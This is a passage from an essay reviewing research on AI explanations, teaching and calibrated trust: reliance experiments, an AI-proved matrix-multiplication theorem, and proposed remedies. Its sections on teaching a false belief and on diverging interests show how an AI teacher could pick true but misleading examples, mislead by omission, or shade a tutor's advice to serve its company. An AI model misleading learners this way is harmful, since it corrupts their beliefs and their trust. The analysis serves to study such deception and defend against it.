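Participants certified the AI in 72 percent of the cases where it was right and 39 percent of those where it was wrong. This pattern is consistent with calibrated trust, but there is only weak evidence that the explanations produced it. Adding the examples made no reliable difference, and participants always saw some explanation before deciding. Their decisions mostly matched whether they agreed with the diagnosis, so doctors who ignored the explanations and trusted their own reading of the X-ray could have produced similar results.

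An earlier study by the same group gives better support for the examples. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that people normally expect an AI to classify an image as they would. Explanations chosen by Bayesian Teaching weakened that assumption and improved their predictions of the AI's classifications. So teaching can give people a more accurate idea of what an AI will do, which they need in order to know when to rely on it.

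### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. Three experiments from 2026 measured how explanations affect people's decisions when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that combined more than one kind of input. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against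 it.

| Experiment and kind of explanation | Right answers accepted, without and with explanation | Mistakes caught, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 62.5%, 89.2% | 27.5%, 47.5% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Palod and colleagues, reasoning trace | 60.4%, 75.0% | 45.8%, 46.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for | 60.4%, 74.0% | 45.8%, 42.0% |
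| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 60.4%, 67.7% | 45.8%, 53.1% |

In every row, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's right answers. They clearly helped people catch its mistakes only in the LSAT experiment, where overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. Those figures imply that the AI was right about 60 percent of the time. People who saw only its answers therefore scored lower than they would have by always accepting them, while people who saw explanations scored higher.

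One likely reason for the difference is that a careful reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against its text. Palod and colleagues, however, deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't solve. An explanation gives readers something to check, which helps only if they are able to check it.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for traces don't really show this, because people caught as many mistakes with a trace as without one. The benefit of hearing both sides is also uncertain. Each group of only 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a seven-point gain could easily be due to chance.

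More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 percent of the time, although another model had written it afterwards. They rated the actual reasoning trace helpful only 57 percent of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, although half of all the answers in the experiment were wrong. A teacher can therefore gain people's trust by making them feel they understand, without being any more reliable.

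Better design may reduce this effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. But caution alone doesn't solve the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice with a standing disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer implied rather than stated. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally became no better at deciding when to rely on the advice.

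Participants in the three 2026 experiments received explanations but taught the AI nothing, so the results don't show how teaching an AI affects trust in it. The best evidence on teaching comes from robots such as Leonardo, whose teachers noticed a misunderstanding sooner when they could see where the robot was looking. This kind of evidence can show whether the learner has understood the lesson, but not whether it is competent at anything else or what it will do with what it has learned.

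### Teaching a false belief

A system that models what people believe can use that model to mislead them. The teacher's equation favours the examples that most raise the learner's belief in a hypothesis, and it has no term for whether the hypothesis is true. If the teacher wants the learner to believe a falsehood, the same equation favours the most misleading examples.

In the earlier example of the toy with functions A and B, the demonstrator might want the learner to think the toy has only A. A literal learner who sees A alone assigns a probability of 3/4 to "A only". Seeing B, or both, would reduce that to zero. Under the equation, this demonstrator therefore always shows A alone for any α above zero, which misleads the learner without showing anything false.

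A learner who expects a helpful teacher is even worse off. With α = 1, such a learner gives "A only" a probability of 9/10. The learner can limit the damage by allowing for the possibility of deception. If δ is the probability that the demonstrator wants the learner to believe "A only" regardless of the truth, the chance of seeing A alone when the toy has both functions is

(1 − δ) × 1/9 + δ.

Bayes's rule then gives:

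| Probability of a deceiver (δ) | Learner's belief in "A only" after seeing A alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the demonstration teaches the learner nothing. A suspicious learner is better protected from deceivers but also learns less from an honest teacher.

In the trial with radiologists, the equation was also used to choose examples that supported false conclusions. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and the procedure chose examples that would lead the simulated learner to the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right. This was harmless because the researchers wanted participants to learn what the AI would say, and told them whether each example diagnosis was right. A company could use the same procedure to make its product's mistakes look convincing.

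Defenders of exchange can reply that a learner who asks questions and tries things out is harder to fool. A child who keeps playing with the toy may find B. Gweon and colleagues suggest that learners can protect themselves by comparing a lesson with what they already know, and by giving less weight to a teacher who seems ignorant or malicious. They want machines to apply the same checks to the people who supply their data.

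This defence is weakest when the learner knows least, which is also when she most needs a teacher. Two-way exchange can also help an AI system deceive skilfully, because someone who teaches it about her work and asks it questions shows it what she knows, what she wants and what she is unlikely to check. The system needs the same information to teach her honestly.

Good intentions wouldn't rule out every problem either. In the subliminal learning experiments, models passed on preferences through lists of numbers, and this required no intent.

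### When interests diverge

Economists call communication "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing to send it and is not bound by it. Dafoe and colleagues, citing a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel, note that cheap talk generally works better the more the two sides' interests align. When their interests are completely opposed, neither side has any reason to listen to the other.

A simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model shows how information is lost between these extremes. Suppose a student needs an amount of practice θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants to practise exactly that much. Only her AI tutor knows θ. The company that trained the tutor earns more when she uses it, and would like her to practise θ + 0.1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the amount it wants.

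If the student believed exact figures, a tutor that served the company would overstate them by 0.1, so she has no reason to believe them. A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the tutor recommends "a little" practice when θ is below some boundary x, and "a lot" when it is above. The student then does best to practise the average amount for each message, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. The tutor has no reason to misreport if, at the boundary, the company's preferred amount is halfway between the two:

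x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2],

which gives x = 0.3. The student can learn whether she needs more or less than 0.3, and nothing more precise. If the company wanted her to practise 0.25 more than she needs, the boundary would fall to zero and the tutor's advice would be worthless to her.

In an assistance game, this problem can't arise because the person and the robot receive the same reward. A commercial tutor's training might also serve its students well, but students can't tell from its advice, because a tutor that served the company would have reason to sound just as helpful.

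Learners can check much of what they are taught. A student who has learned a method for adding fractions can try it on a problem with a known answer, and a cook can taste the result of a recipe. These checks provide evidence of the teacher's competence. Advice about how much more to practice is harder to test, as is a claim that there is nothing else worth learning.

Dafoe and colleagues list other ways to make communication credible. A costly signal works if sending it would burden a dishonest sender more than an honest one. A reputation gives the sender something to lose, and tamper-proof records let others check what happened. They also raise the possibility of rules requiring machines to identify themselves as machines and commit to avoiding deception. These measures depend on other people and institutions, so they aren't available in a private exchange between one student and one tutor.

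### A theorem people can rely on before they understand it

Some AI results need no trust in the system that produced them. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports on an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, of how quickly the work of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) grows with their size. According to the proof, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations for very large n, and no method can improve on that exponent. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

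Maier reports that the exponent also has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a sound checker would reject a dishonest system's proof of a false theorem. People can then rely on the result without following the proof themselves. The argument's starting point is therefore too strong, because sound trust in a result doesn't always require evidence of the source's competence or intentions.

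People still have to understand the statement of the theorem, because a proof about a slightly different quantity would also pass the checker. Someone has to confirm that the formal definitions mean what mathematicians take them to mean, which is usually much less work than following the proof.

The proof also justifies confidence in this theorem, not in whatever the system produces next. A system with a long list of checked proofs is evidently good at mathematics, but its proofs don't show whether its medical advice is sound or what it leaves out of a lesson. A mathematician who knows only that the exponent is 9/4 would still have to be taught the ideas behind the proof to use them on another problem. According to Maier, OpenAI published the faster method in October and outside researchers have since proved it again, so some of this knowledge may already be passing to people.

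The theorem is a hard case for the argument because checking did what exchange was supposed to do, and did it better. Teaching can add more in medicine, essay writing or housework, where nobody has a formal checker, but learners there will also find it harder to tell a sound lesson from one that is only persuasive.

### Remedies that don't depend on the lesson

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose standards for AI systems that find, judge and produce knowledge without constant supervision. They want such systems to show competence, to make claims that others can prove wrong (falsifiability), and to behave with what they call epistemic virtue. They also want provenance, or reliable records of where information came from. The proposals address different weaknesses in the argument from teaching:

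| Remedy | What it involves | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Expert-supervised tests in each field, including tests of whether knowledge stays up to date | Fluent but unreliable teaching | A capable system can still deceive |
| Falsifiability | A record of the evidence and reasoning, and of what would overturn the conclusion | Claims that a learner can't check | The record may not match how the system reached its answer |
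| Epistemic virtue | Truthfulness, honesty about limits, willingness to revise beliefs | Deception and selective omission | Good behaviour in tests may not last outside them |
| Provenance | Signed records of which system produced something, from what sources and on whose authority | Hidden or forged sources | An identified source can still be wrong |

Falsifiability comes closest to the benefit that teaching is supposed to bring. An ordinary explanation gives reasons to accept a conclusion. Marchal and colleagues also want the system to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. For example, an AI that detected a collapsed lung might report that its diagnosis depended on one faint line at the edge of the image, so a radiologist would know to check that line.

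They acknowledge that this is difficult with current models. A model's written reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards, and long explanations can overwhelm users or give them misplaced confidence. They hope that research on the inner workings of neural networks will eventually let auditors check which evidence a system actually used.

Provenance has some direct experimental support. In research that *PaperTrail* cites, verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The students in Pal and colleagues' study also said that citations would make them more willing to trust AI, but that added trust is good only if somebody checks the citations. Records of training data would also help against subliminal learning, because the strength of the effect depended heavily on which model had produced the data. However, Marchal and colleagues warn that detailed records of who made what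 could also be used for surveillance.

One proposal for encouraging virtue is to reduce an agent's reward when it reaches its goal by misleading someone. This requires somebody to notice the deception. If the agent misleads by omission, the evaluator has to know more than the learner. Participants in Bass and colleagues' study did, because they had seen everything a device could do before they judged the teacher. Experts could test an AI tutor in the same way, by comparing the information it has about a subject with what it includes in its lessons.
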